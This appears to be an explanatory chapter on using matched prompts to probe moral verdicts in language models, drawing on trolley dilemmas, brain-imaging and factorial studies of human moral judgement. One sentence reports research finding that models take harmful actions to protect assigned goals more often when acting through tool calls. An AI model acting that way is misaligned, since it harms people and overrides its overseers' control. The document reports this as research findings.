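# Using matched prompts to find what drives moral judgements in language models

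## Matched moral prompts and how a language model reaches a verdict

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether a lie was justified or whether a friend behaved badly. The model usually gives an answer, but the answer alone does not show what it depended on. To find out, researchers often use matched prompts, which are two descriptions of a case that differ in only one respect. If the model judges the act acceptable in one version and wrong in the other, then, chance aside, something that differs between the versions changed the verdict. Identifying what that was is harder than it looks. The method comes from moral philosophy and psychology, and its most famous pair of cases illustrates the difficulty.

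### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch dilemma, an empty railway car is rolling out of control and will kill five people on the track unless a man flips a switch. The switch would send the car onto a side track, where it would kill one person.

In the footbridge dilemma, the car is again rolling towards five people, but the man is standing on a bridge over the track. He is too light to slow the car down, but a large stranger next to him is heavy enough. If the man pushes the stranger off the bridge, the car hits and kills the stranger and never reaches the five. If he does nothing, the five die.

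Both cases trade one death against five, but people judge them differently. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reported that everybody she had asked thought it impermissible to push the man, while she took it that a bystander may throw the switch. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put versions close to the ones above to 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to act in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young, male and college-educated, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion in any country. In all 42 countries, though, a larger share of visitors chose to act in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

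The two texts differ in much more than whether someone is used as a means or killed by hand, so we can't tell from them alone whether people object to either of those things.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | The man touches only a switch | The man pushes the victim |
| Role of the victim | The five would survive even if the side track were empty | Only the victim's body saves the five |
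| Verb | "flips", "divert" | "pushes" |
| Victim's location | On a side track | On the bridge, next to the man |
| Victim's description | One person | A large person, with a remark about weight |
| Length in Awad and colleagues' wording | About 120 words | About 145 words |

The two dilemmas have also been in print for decades, almost certainly not equally often or with the same commentary. This hardly matters for a person who has never heard of trolley problems, but a language model has learned from a large part of what people have published, so its answer may repeat the usual verdict on a famous case. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reruns an earlier experiment whose prompt named "the Trolley Problem" and adds a version that describes the runaway trolley without naming the problem, because the name might trigger a default answer learned in training.

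The *verdict* is the answer on whether the act is right, wrong or permissible. A *factor* is a property of the described case that might affect the verdict, such as whether the agent touches the victim. A *matched pair* is two prompts written to differ only in the factor under study, and a *confound* is anything else that differs between them. The switch and the footbridge are a poor matched pair because, whichever row of the table a researcher is studying, the other rows are confounds.

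Thomson already had a way of pulling the rows apart. To decide whether an agent uses the victim, she asked whether the agent could still save the five if the victim had vanished just beforehand. In the switch case he could, and in the footbridge case he could not. She then changed the switch case so that the side track loops back towards the five, and only the victim's body keeps the car from reaching them. Now the agent needs the victim, yet touches nobody. Awad and colleagues included this loop case as well, and 72% chose to act. So 9 of the 30 percentage points between switch and footbridge appear when the victim becomes necessary, and 21 more on the way from the loop to the bridge, where touch, verb, location and description all change together. (This simple addition also assumes that the factors do not affect one another.)

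Thomson also had a case that tests whether touch matters. The man is leaning on a low handrail, and wobbling the rail is enough to topple him. She thought this no more permissible than shoving him. That is one philosopher's judgement, but if it is right, touching the victim is not what makes the push in the footbridge case wrong.

Details that nobody meant to vary can also confound a comparison. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised a widely used set of dilemmas in *Moral judgment reloaded*. They found that the potential victim in one dilemma was the foreman of a nuclear plant that seemed to have neglected its safety rules, which made him easier to sacrifice than a random bystander. Some dilemmas were worded in terms of killing and others in terms of saving, and that difference alone shifts people's answers.

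The wording of the final question also affects the answers. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, point to an experiment in which participants judged footbridge-type acts wrong in 69% of answers, which suggests that they found them permissible in the other 31%, but only 8% of answers to "Would you…?" were yes. A squeamish person can think an act permissible and still expect not to do it, so only the question about wrongness elicits a moral verdict.

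### Three questions

With language models, researchers use matched prompts to answer three questions:

- Which factor in the text moves the verdict?
- Where in the model is that factor represented?
- Which components of the model does the verdict depend on?

It is easy to confuse which features of a prompt change a model's verdict with how the model represents those features. Suppose a model approves of flipping the switch in the trolley problem but condemns pushing someone, and careful rewriting of the prompts has narrowed the cause down to physical contact. We would then know what in the text matters, but not whether the model has anything like a general notion of contact or only a link between certain verbs and the word "wrong".

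Even if a researcher can tell from the model's internal activity whether a case involves contact, the verdict may not depend on that information. A model trained on ordinary text will represent many facts about a story, and most of them, such as the colour of the agent's clothes, have no bearing on whether the act was wrong.

Finding components that the verdict depends on does not identify the factor behind it either. Some part of the model has to turn an unfavourable assessment into the word "wrong", and removing that part would spoil every verdict, whether it was based on contact, dishonesty or theft.

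Kahane and Shackel made a similar distinction in their criticism of brain research on the two dilemmas. They argued that behavioural experiments are the best way to find the factor that makes people respond differently to the dilemmas, while researchers can use brain imaging to look for the processes behind the responses even if nobody yet knows the factor.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives a measured example of the gap between representing information and depending on it. The researchers tested 14 models on pairs of short phrases that differed in a moral standard or in another standard, such as etiquette or prudence. After a few example sentences, the models had to complete "[phrase] is a matter of". For 81 to 92% of the prompts, they gave the highest probability to the standard that human annotators had chosen, so they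 do represent the information. In eight of the models, the researchers then removed the part of the internal activity associated with moral words, or replaced it with the part associated with another standard. In seven of the eight, this reduced the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2 to 11%, and so small an effect could not have been predicted from the completion results alone. The true dependence could be larger, because the intervention changed one layer at a time and the same information may survive elsewhere.

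### The parts of a model

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, then revises the vector in a series of steps called *layers*. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer, which many papers call the residual stream.

Each layer changes the hidden state in two ways. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. In "Pushing a stranger off a bridge is morally", a head working at the last word can bring in information from "Pushing". *Neurons*, the units in the other part of the layer, work only on the hidden state of a single token. Even Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model Liga and colleagues tested, has 512 attention heads.

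Information in these models moves only forward through the text, so two matched prompts produce identical hidden states up to the first word that differs. Any difference in the answer must start at the changed words and travel from there to the end of the prompt. This makes matched pairs convenient for tracing a verdict through a model. Liga and colleagues also gave both versions of every pair the same number of tokens, so that each hidden state in one version has a counterpart at the same position in the other. Researchers can then copy activity from one run into the other and see whether the answer changes.

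At the last token, the model converts the final hidden state into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here w is one candidate for the next token, and the sum runs over all candidates v, so the probabilities, called *next-word probabilities*, add up to one. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

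Developers first train a model only to continue text, which produces a *base model*. Further training to follow instructions produces an *instruction-tuned model*. An instruction-tuned model will normally answer a moral question, whereas a base model may continue it with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

### Turning a verdict into a number

The model computes the probabilities before it writes anything, so a researcher can read a verdict directly from them. For example, a researcher could compare two invented prompts, "Breaking a window to rescue a trapped dog is morally" and "Breaking a window to frighten a trapped dog is morally". A model might give these probabilities for the next word.

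| Next word | rescue | frighten |
|---|---|---|
| justified | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| right | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| acceptable | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| wrong | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| unacceptable | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| bad | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| all other words | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The score of a prompt is the total for the positive words minus the total for the negative words. For "rescue" that is 0.47 − 0.12 = 0.35, and for "frighten" it is 0.08 − 0.54 = −0.46. The *verdict gap* is the difference between the two scores, 0.35 − (−0.46) = 0.81. Liga and colleagues calculate the gap this way, using 14 positive and 14 negative words, and leave out pairs with a gap below 0.02, where there is hardly any difference to explain.

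The gap between two scores does not show whether the model approves of or condemns each act. Scores of −0.2 and −0.5 give a gap of 0.3, although the model condemns both acts. A large gap also does not show that the intended factor produced it. "Rescue" is a pleasant word and "frighten" an unpleasant one, so a model that only tallied the tone of the words would also produce a large gap on this pair.

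The score works only if the answer words receive a fair amount of probability. The word "morally" helps by making an evaluative continuation likely, but it is also a *cue word*, meaning that it prompts a moral answer whatever the case describes. Without it, many kinds of words can follow "is", and evaluative words received only 2 to 16% of the probability in Llama-3.2-1B. Liga and colleagues raised this to 31 to 63% by putting two short sentences before the prompt, one describing a sunny day as good and the other describing a flat tire as bad.

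Where the answer words remain rare, the score is the log of the positive total minus the log of the negative total. For the two prompts in the invented pair, this gives about 1.37 and −1.91, a gap of 3.27. If every answer word became a tenth as likely, the gap without logarithms would shrink to 0.08, while the logarithmic gap would stay at 3.27.

Other studies score whole statements or replies. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compares the log-probability of a statement containing a word like "ethical" with that of the same statement containing "unethical". *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds up the probability of all replies that express a given choice and averages over several ways of asking.

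### What the number leaves out

Scoring a model on "right" and "wrong" most obviously loses the answers that take no side. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), several of the model's 31 free-text replies to trolley prompts contain no verdict. They give an argument for diverting the trolley, then leave the decision to the reader's own principles. The score would still assign each of these prompts a number. Newer models also give some answers that take no side. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected over a million replies from eight current models and found that 85% of free one-sentence replies took a side, against 99% of replies that had to open with yes or no. The models probably gave some of those extra verdicts only because of the required format.

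Instruction-tuned models add a complication because their first word often reflects a habit of beginning replies a certain way. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B put 0.995 of the probability on one opening token, while its base version spread it more widely. Forcing a different opening hardly changed how often the tuned model got the answer right. On opinion questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that for one small chat model, now old, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written answer 66% of the time, partly because the model refused to answer. For plain yes/no questions, Huang and colleagues found that the opening word and the sentence after it disagreed in only 3.3% of replies.

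Liga and colleagues avoid the opening habit by giving instruction-tuned models text to complete without the chat format. The drawback is that ordinary users never use the models this way.

Comparing two versions of a prompt cancels some of these problems, because a habit that affects both equally does not change the gap between their scores. But a tendency to refuse may affect one version more than the other. If "frighten" moved half of the probability on the answer words to the start of a refusal, the score for that version would go from −0.46 to −0.23 and the gap from 0.81 to 0.58, even though the ratio between the probabilities of "wrong" and "right" would stay the same. The logarithmic gap would not change, which is a good reason to report both gaps.

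A next-word score also captures the verdict before the model writes any reasoning. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios with reasoning mode on and with it off or at its minimum. The verdict changed in 1 to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the ethical theory the model named as its basis changed in 9 to 19%. An early reading is therefore a fair approximation of the verdict in most cases, but a worse guide to the grounds a model would give for it.

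It is less clear how far any such score predicts how a model will act. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites earlier work by Hu and Levy in which directly measured probabilities revealed judgements that models did not reliably state when asked in words, which is a reason to use the probabilities. But in the paper's own experiments, models facing the same conflict made harmful choices more often when they acted through a tool call, a command that other software carries out, than when they picked one of two stated options.

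## Brain-imaging studies that compared personal and impersonal dilemmas

In 2001 a Princeton University group led by Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. The group wanted to explain why most people accept one death in the switch dilemma but reject it in the footbridge dilemma, so it compared brain activity on sets of dilemmas modelled on each. Comparing a language model's hidden states on two sets of prompts relies on much the same assumptions, and the brain studies show how those assumptions can fail.

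### Subtracting one task from another

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the oxygen level of the blood in each small region of the brain. This level changes as nearby nerve cells become more or less active. A scan of someone judging a dilemma is hard to interpret by itself, because the person is also reading, remembering and getting ready to press a button. Researchers therefore scan the same person on a second task that involves the same processes except the one they are studying. In this method, called *cognitive subtraction*, they subtract the activity in the second task from the activity in the first and attribute the difference to that process.

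The remainder belongs to the added process only if adding it leaves the other processes unchanged, an assumption known as *pure insertion*. Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argued in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* that this assumption does not hold for the brain. They used the example of naming objects, where part of the lower temporal lobe responds when people recognise an object. Retrieving a name by itself does not activate this region, but its response to an object changed a great deal when people also had to retrieve the object's name.

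Some invented activity levels for such a region show what this does to a subtraction.

| | No name to retrieve | Name to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| No object to recognise | 10 | 10 |
| Object to recognise | 12 | 16 |

The effect of retrieving a name depends on whether there is an object to recognise. A researcher who ran only one row of tasks would miss this, and would wrongly conclude either that the region retrieves names (from the bottom row, where the difference is 16 − 12 = 4) or that it has nothing to do with names (from the top row, where the difference is 10 − 10 = 0). This dependence is called an *interaction*, and its size here is (16 − 12) − (10 − 10) = 4. Computing it takes all four cells, so Friston and colleagues used a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of two factors.

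### Greene's sixty dilemmas

Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, used a battery of 60 short dilemmas. Some had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take the bus or the train given a time limit, or which of two coupons to use at a store. Two coders sorted the moral ones. A dilemma counted as *personal* if the proposed action met three criteria:

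- It could reasonably be expected to lead to serious bodily harm.
- The harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group.
- The harm would not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

All other moral dilemmas counted as *impersonal*. The footbridge dilemma is personal, and so are stealing one person's organs to save five others and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The switch dilemma meets the first two criteria and is impersonal only because the man deflects an existing threat. Other dilemmas are impersonal for different reasons; keeping the money from a lost wallet, for example, injures nobody.

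In *Using SPM 12's Second-Level Bayesian Inference Procedure for fMRI Analysis*, Han and Park (2018) used data from the battery and counted 22 personal, 18 impersonal and 20 non-moral dilemmas in it. Other versions of the battery differ by a few items.

Greene and colleagues proposed that people reach different verdicts because the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch. If so, brain areas linked with emotion should be more active during personal dilemmas.

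They tested this in two experiments with nine students each. Participants read each dilemma on three screens at their own pace, for up to 46 seconds in total, and pressed a button to judge the action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". For each dilemma, the analysis used eight brain images taken two seconds apart, with four before the answer, one during it and three after, because blood flow lags behind nerve activity by several seconds.

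Personal dilemmas produced more activity than either of the other types in three areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion: the medial frontal gyrus (behind the middle of the forehead), the posterior cingulate gyrus (on the midline further back), and the angular gyrus on both sides (near the junction of the parietal and temporal lobes). They produced less activity in the right middle frontal gyrus and parts of both parietal lobes, which earlier studies had linked with working memory. The second experiment reproduced these results except for the one in the middle frontal gyrus. In several of the areas, activity did not differ reliably between impersonal moral dilemmas and the questions about trains and coupons.

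A brain scan shows only where blood flow changed. Greene and colleagues inferred emotion from these changes because the same areas had responded to emotional material in other researchers' experiments. Researchers call this *reverse inference*, and it is weak when an area does several jobs. If the medial frontal gyrus is also active when people think about a stranger's intentions, extra activity there does not show that participants felt more emotion.

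Reaction times provided separate evidence. People are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green because they automatically read the word, which interferes with naming the colour. Greene and colleagues expected people who approve of pushing the stranger to be slow too, because they have to answer against an emotional response. In the second experiment, "appropriate" answers to personal dilemmas took significantly longer than "inappropriate" ones, while the other two types of dilemma showed no such difference. The group took this as a strong sign that emotion influences the judgement rather than merely accompanying it.

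People might be slow simply because they are giving an unusual answer, so the second experiment included personal dilemmas in which most people approve of the harm. In one, a parent must smother a crying baby or the noise will lead enemy soldiers to everyone in hiding. Most participants called this appropriate, but they still took longer than people who gave the usual answer of "inappropriate" to cases like the footbridge. Personal dilemmas might also affect brain activity simply because they contain more emotional words. To test this, five participants also named the colours of emotional and neutral words, and many of the emotional words came from the dilemmas. The emotional words did not activate the areas that personal dilemmas had activated.

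No version of this experiment could have answered Friston and colleagues' objection, though. It had personal moral, impersonal moral and non-moral dilemmas, but none of the non-moral ones involved close physical action, such as whether to push a heavy crate off a bridge by hand or with a machine. So it could not separate a response to physical action in general from one that occurs only when the action is morally questionable.

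In a second study, *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) reported that difficult personal dilemmas engaged the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the midline. Both regions are linked to abstract reasoning and cognitive control. The study had 38 participants, according to a meta-analysis that includes it, *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026).

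The two studies together led to the *dual-process theory* of moral judgement. On this theory, an automatic emotional response makes people reluctant to harm the victim, while slower, controlled reasoning favours the option that saves more lives. Reasoning usually prevails in impersonal dilemmas, where the emotional response is weak. The emotional response usually prevails in personal dilemmas, and the few people who approve of the harm must override it. Greene called approval in such cases *utilitarian*, after the theory that an act is right if it produces the most well-being overall. He called refusal *deontological*, after theories in which some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they have better consequences.

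Kahane and Shackel point out that the 2004 study classed dilemmas as easy or difficult by each participant's reaction times, so the same dilemma could count as easy for one person and difficult for another. By this measure, the footbridge dilemma, which the theory was supposed to explain, was typically easy. Long reaction times can come from conflict between emotion and reasoning, but also from doubt about whether the plan would work.

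### Damaged and disrupted brains

A brain area can become more active during a judgement even if the judgement doesn't depend on it. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) therefore tested patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is important for emotion. If emotional responses hold people back from sacrificing one person to save several, these patients should be more willing to do it.

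Koenigs and colleagues used 21 of Greene's personal dilemmas. In 8 of them, all participants, with or without brain damage, rejected the supposedly utilitarian option, except for one healthy participant in one dilemma. The researchers called these 8 dilemmas "low conflict" and based their main claim on the other 13, in which the patients were more willing than other people to sacrifice someone. This is better evidence that emotion affects the verdict than a scan of healthy people. But brain damage is rarely confined to one region, and patients have had time to find other ways of deciding.

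Magnetic stimulation through the skull avoids both problems, because it disrupts a small region of a healthy brain for about half a second. In *TMS affects moral judgment*, Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014) stimulated 17 people as they answered questions from Greene's battery. Each received pulses over either the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or the right temporoparietal junction, an area behind and above the ear used to work out what others think. The pulses began 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds after the question appeared.

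Participants called about 80% of the personal actions inappropriate when they received pulses over the prefrontal site at 2.5 seconds, compared with about 60% at the other three times. This fits the dual-process theory if the pulses weakened the reasoning that normally counters the emotional response, but I would not give this result much weight.

 Only about eight people received pulses at each site, and the two sites differed significantly at just one of the four times tested.

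### What the dilemmas asked people to weigh

Kahane and Shackel found a serious flaw in Greene's battery, which also affects the patient study and the stimulation study because both took their dilemmas from it. To study how people judge cases like the footbridge and the switch, researchers need many dilemmas that set a better overall outcome against a duty not to harm. Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the battery's dilemmas independently. The philosophers classified only 45% of the impersonal and 48% of the personal dilemmas as setting consequences against duty. Many of the others involved self-interest.

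In one of the personal dilemmas, a young architect visits a building site with a boss who makes everyone miserable. The architect could push the boss off the building, and everyone would think it was an accident. The push would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person and would not deflect an existing threat, so the case meets all three criteria, like the footbridge case. But only the boss's life is at stake, so a committed utilitarian would say no, and a person who says yes is unlikely to be doing so for the greater good.

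When Greene and colleagues averaged over each group, they were therefore partly comparing murder for convenience with keeping the cash from a lost wallet. Brain activity could differ between those two cases for many reasons that play no part in the difference between the switch and footbridge dilemmas.

Koenigs and colleagues left out the eight "low conflict" dilemmas. This removed six unsuitable dilemmas that involved self-interest, but it also removed a useful one that philosophers have long used to argue about utilitarianism, the choice whether to kill one patient and transplant his organs into others. Agreement among participants is therefore a poor guide to what a dilemma is about. Kahane and Shackel also asked 18 people without philosophical training how intuitive the options were in nine of the personal dilemmas. In three, neither option was intuitive, and in one, the option that maximised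 welfare was clearly the intuitive choice, whereas in the footbridge dilemma most people have a strong intuition against pushing.

Koenigs and colleagues answered the criticism in 2008 by reanalysing their data using only the dilemmas that were suitable under Kahane and Shackel's classification. The patients were still significantly more willing to sacrifice one person for several, so the unsuitable dilemmas do not explain the result. This makes it one of the more robust findings from the battery.

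The meaning of the patients' answers is less certain, because Koenigs and colleagues asked whether participants *would* do the act. Kahane and Shackel's objection to that question applies here, since the damage may have changed what the patients thought permissible or only made them less squeamish.

Greene's word "appropriate" has a different weakness, which is that it does not distinguish permitted acts from required ones. Someone who thinks pushing is permitted may think refusing is permitted too, whereas a utilitarian who believes that pushing saves the most well-being has to say it is required. Wording can also affect reaction times. In an experiment that Kahane and Shackel cite, people took about equally long to answer "Is it wrong to…?" in moral and non-moral scenarios, but their times for "Would you…?" differed between the two.

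Kahane and Shackel had another objection to calling the patients utilitarian, based on how the same patients had played the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A utilitarian should rarely reject an unfair offer, because doing so costs both players money, but the patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people did.

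A person can also approve of pushing the stranger while believing that killing is normally wrong even when it would do some good. Such a person thinks that saving five lives outweighs the prohibition, and might refuse to push if it would save only two. In unpublished work, Kahane and Shackel found no significant positive correlation between people's willingness to sacrifice someone in such dilemmas and willingness to lie to prevent significant harm. The dilemmas do not measure a general commitment to judging acts by their consequences, though they may well measure how people weigh lives against a prohibition on killing.

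### Slow answers and easy questions

In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (2009), McGuire, Langdon and colleagues re-examined the reaction times and traced the effect to a small number of Greene's dilemmas. Cases like the architect's can produce such an effect without any conflict between emotion and reasoning.

Suppose a participant answers ten personal dilemmas. Six are hard, and each takes seven seconds whatever the answer. The participant calls the action appropriate in three of these and inappropriate in the other three. The remaining four dilemmas are like the architect's, and the participant calls the action inappropriate in four seconds each time. The "appropriate" answers then take 7 seconds on average, and the "inappropriate" ones take (3 × 7 + 4 × 4) / 7, or about 5.3 seconds. Approval looks about 1.7 seconds slower, although it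 takes no longer than disapproval in any single dilemma.

The comparison is flawed because the two averages come from different dilemmas. Greene and colleagues' check with the crying baby dilemma has the same flaw, since it compares answers to one group of dilemmas with answers to another. A fairer test would be to compare people who gave different answers to the *same* dilemma, then check whether the difference holds across many dilemmas.

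In his reply, *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) argued that McGuire and colleagues had confused the distinction with the dual-process theory, which does not depend on it. He pointed to newer behavioural experiments and to studies of patients, brain activity and induced emotion. His group had already described the distinction in 2001 as a useful "first cut" that was by no means definitive. The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory but a weaker defence of the 2001 paper, where the reaction times were the main reason to think that emotion influenced the judgements.

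*In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) applied similar methods to data from a different study, and also defended both the distinction and the theory. However, the two groups of dilemmas differ in many ways, so even a reliable difference in how people respond to them would not show which features people are responding to.

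### Physical harm and gruesome wording

Horne and Powell (2016) examined that problem in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* They noticed that all of the personal dilemmas in Greene's battery seemed to involve physical harm, but only about half of the impersonal ones did. The personal dilemmas also described more gruesome acts, such as cutting off a man's head or subjecting children to painful medical experiments, while an impersonal one might involve voting for an environmental policy that will harm someone. Readers could find the personal dilemmas more upsetting for that reason alone.

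In the first experiment, 261 people each read one of 44 dilemmas from the battery and rated their emotions before and after. They then judged the action on a six-point scale from completely inappropriate to completely appropriate. Personal dilemmas provoked stronger negative emotions and harsher judgements, as the dual-process theory predicts. But in a second experiment, other participants rated the personal dilemmas as much more harmful and more graphic than the impersonal ones.

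Horne and Powell then prepared eight closely matched pairs, mostly by revising dilemmas from an earlier study by Moore and colleagues. In one pair, a fire threatens a space station, and the safety system will not start while an astronaut is in a doorway. In the personal version, the astronaut is stuck there, and someone can push him back into the burning module. In the impersonal version, someone can press a switch that seals the doorway before he reaches it. Either way, he dies and the others live. Raters found the two versions of the revised dilemmas about equally harmful. They still tended to find the personal versions more graphic, but with only 16 texts the difference was not statistically significant.

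A third experiment repeated the first with these pairs and 616 participants. Horne and Powell measured how much of the variation in anger and disgust came from reading any dilemma at all, and how much came from the additional effect of reading a personal one.

| | Greene's battery | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean approval, personal dilemmas (1 to 6) | 2.82 | 2.98 |
| Mean approval, impersonal dilemmas (1 to 6) | 3.47 | 3.75 |
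| Difference in approval | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Variation in anger and disgust due to the personal version, relative to that due to reading any dilemma | about 29% | under 3% |

The matching removed most of the emotional difference but left the difference in judgements intact. If the emotional difference had been producing the difference in judgements, both should have shrunk. Horne and Powell also estimated that 0.03 points of the effect on the judgement scale passed through anger and disgust, while 0.72 points did not.

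The questionnaire could have missed some of what participants felt. They spent about a minute filling it in after reading, and a flash of alarm might have faded by then or never reached awareness. The estimate of how much of the effect passed through emotion also rests on correlations, since nobody manipulated the participants' anger. Still, anyone who explains the verdicts by emotion has to say why such a large drop in reported emotion changed them so little.

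The pairs confirm that people judge the personal version more harshly when the physical harm is about the same, but they do not isolate the reason, because pushing an astronaut and pressing a switch differ in touch, effort and distance. Other experiments, including one Greene's group published in 2009, varied such factors separately.

### What later scans agree on

By 2026 there were enough imaging studies of moral dilemmas to look for recurring results. Fu and colleagues pooled 22 articles on dilemmas, covering 713 participants, along with 28 articles on moral tasks without a dilemma, such as judging an obvious wrong. Each article lists the brain coordinates where activity differed most between two conditions. Fu and colleagues tested whether the coordinates from different articles lie closer together than expected by chance.

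For the dilemmas, brain activations cluster in the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (the upper middle part of the frontal lobe), the left precuneus near the posterior cingulate, and the temporoparietal junction on both sides. The clusters remained when Fu and colleagues added simulated studies with random coordinates to allow for unpublished null results. They are also close to those Greene and colleagues found with nine students. The main medial frontal peaks in the two papers are less than a centimetre apart, as are those around the precuneus and posterior cingulate, although the papers use slightly different coordinate systems.

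The interpretation of this brain activity has changed much more than its reported locations. In 2001, Greene and colleagues treated activity in these areas as a sign of emotion. Fu and colleagues connect the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex with conflict and cognitive control, the temporoparietal junction with working out other people's thoughts and intentions, and the precuneus with memory and thinking about oneself. They found that areas more closely tied to emotion and value, such as the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, were more consistently active in tasks without a dilemma. These interpretations are also reverse inferences, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, so they could change again.

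The dilemma studies do not converge on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the area that does the controlled reasoning in the dual-process theory. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because most of the studies compared moral dilemmas with non-moral ones. If both kinds require careful reasoning, subtracting the brain activity in one from the other removes the activity that reasoning produces.

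The results for dilemmas and other moral tasks are also hard to compare because the studies used different control tasks. Dilemma studies mostly used non-moral dilemmas, while the others mostly used neutral material or judgements about language. The dilemma studies also put the participant in the position of the person acting in 28 of their 30 comparisons, against 8 of 32 in the other studies. An area that seems to respond to dilemmas might therefore be responding to imagining one's own actions instead.

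The brain areas active in these studies are also not specific to morality. In a review chapter, *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene describes the field as the study of how the brain's general systems work together on problems that people call moral for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. Repeated activity in the same areas is consistent with that view and does not imply that any part of the brain is devoted to morality.

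The distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas started this research, but Fu and colleagues considered the available studies too few to analyse the two types separately in their meta-analysis. Six of the 22 articles on dilemmas report a comparison involving personal dilemmas, including two by Greene's group.

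## Experiments on people that vary several moral factors at once

Even a good matched pair tests a factor in only one setting. With a factorial design, researchers can also see whether the factor affects moral judgements the same way in different settings.

### Two factors, four versions

Two factors that might separate the footbridge case from the switch case are personal force and intention. *Personal force* is present when the agent's own muscles supply the force that hits the victim, as in a push. Intention concerns whether the harm is a *means*, which the agent needs in order to save the others, or a *side effect*, which the agent foresees but does not need. In the invented example below, four groups of people each read one version, and the figures show the percentage of each group who approve of the act.

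| | No personal force | Personal force | Effect of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is a side effect | 80% | 76% | −4 |
| Harm is a means | 70% | 40% | −30 |
| Effect of intention | −10 | −36 | |

The *main effect* of a factor is its average effect over the values of the other factor. For personal force it is (−4 − 30) / 2 = −17 points, and for intention it is (−10 − 36) / 2 = −23 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of personal force, −30 − (−4) = −26 points. The two effects of intention differ by the same amount, −36 − (−10) = −26.

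As in the object-naming example, a researcher who saw only one row would be misled about the factor in general. The main effect of 17 points does not match the effect in either row.

The switch and footbridge cases are roughly in opposite corners of such a table, and approval falls from 80% in the switch corner to 40% in the footbridge corner. Force alone lowers approval by 4 points and intention alone lowers it by 10. The other 26 points of the drop occur only when both are present, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two factors.

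With equal groups, the margin of error on an interaction is twice that on a main effect, because the interaction is the difference between two effects and the main effect is their average. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times as many participants.

### Three factors, one pair at a time

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested intention and two other factors: whether the agent acts or lets the harm happen, and whether the agent touches the victim. They wrote 18 pairs of scenarios, six for each factor, and had 332 volunteers rate every scenario on a website from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

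Some scenarios served in several pairs. In one, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. The comparisons change one thing about Evan's case:

- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, and doesn't.
- Frank pushes the man off by hand.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it.

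Participants judged causing harm by acting worse than letting it happen, harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm with contact worse than harm without it. The difference between the two ratings was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs. The effect size *d* in the table is the mean of this difference divided by its standard deviation across participants.

| Factor | Difference in the boxcar pair (points) | *d* in the six pairs |
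|---|---|---|
| Acting or letting happen | 0.70 | 0.13 to 0.84 |
| Means or side effect | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| Contact or no contact | 1.07 | 0.07 to 0.62 |

The ranges across stories are as informative as the significance tests. Acting rather than letting something happen had an effect six times as large in a story about a pond as in one about a switch, and with 332 people, chance cannot explain so large a difference. Either the rest of the story changes how much the factor counts, or some pairs differ in more than that factor, and pairs designed to vary one factor cannot show which explanation is right.

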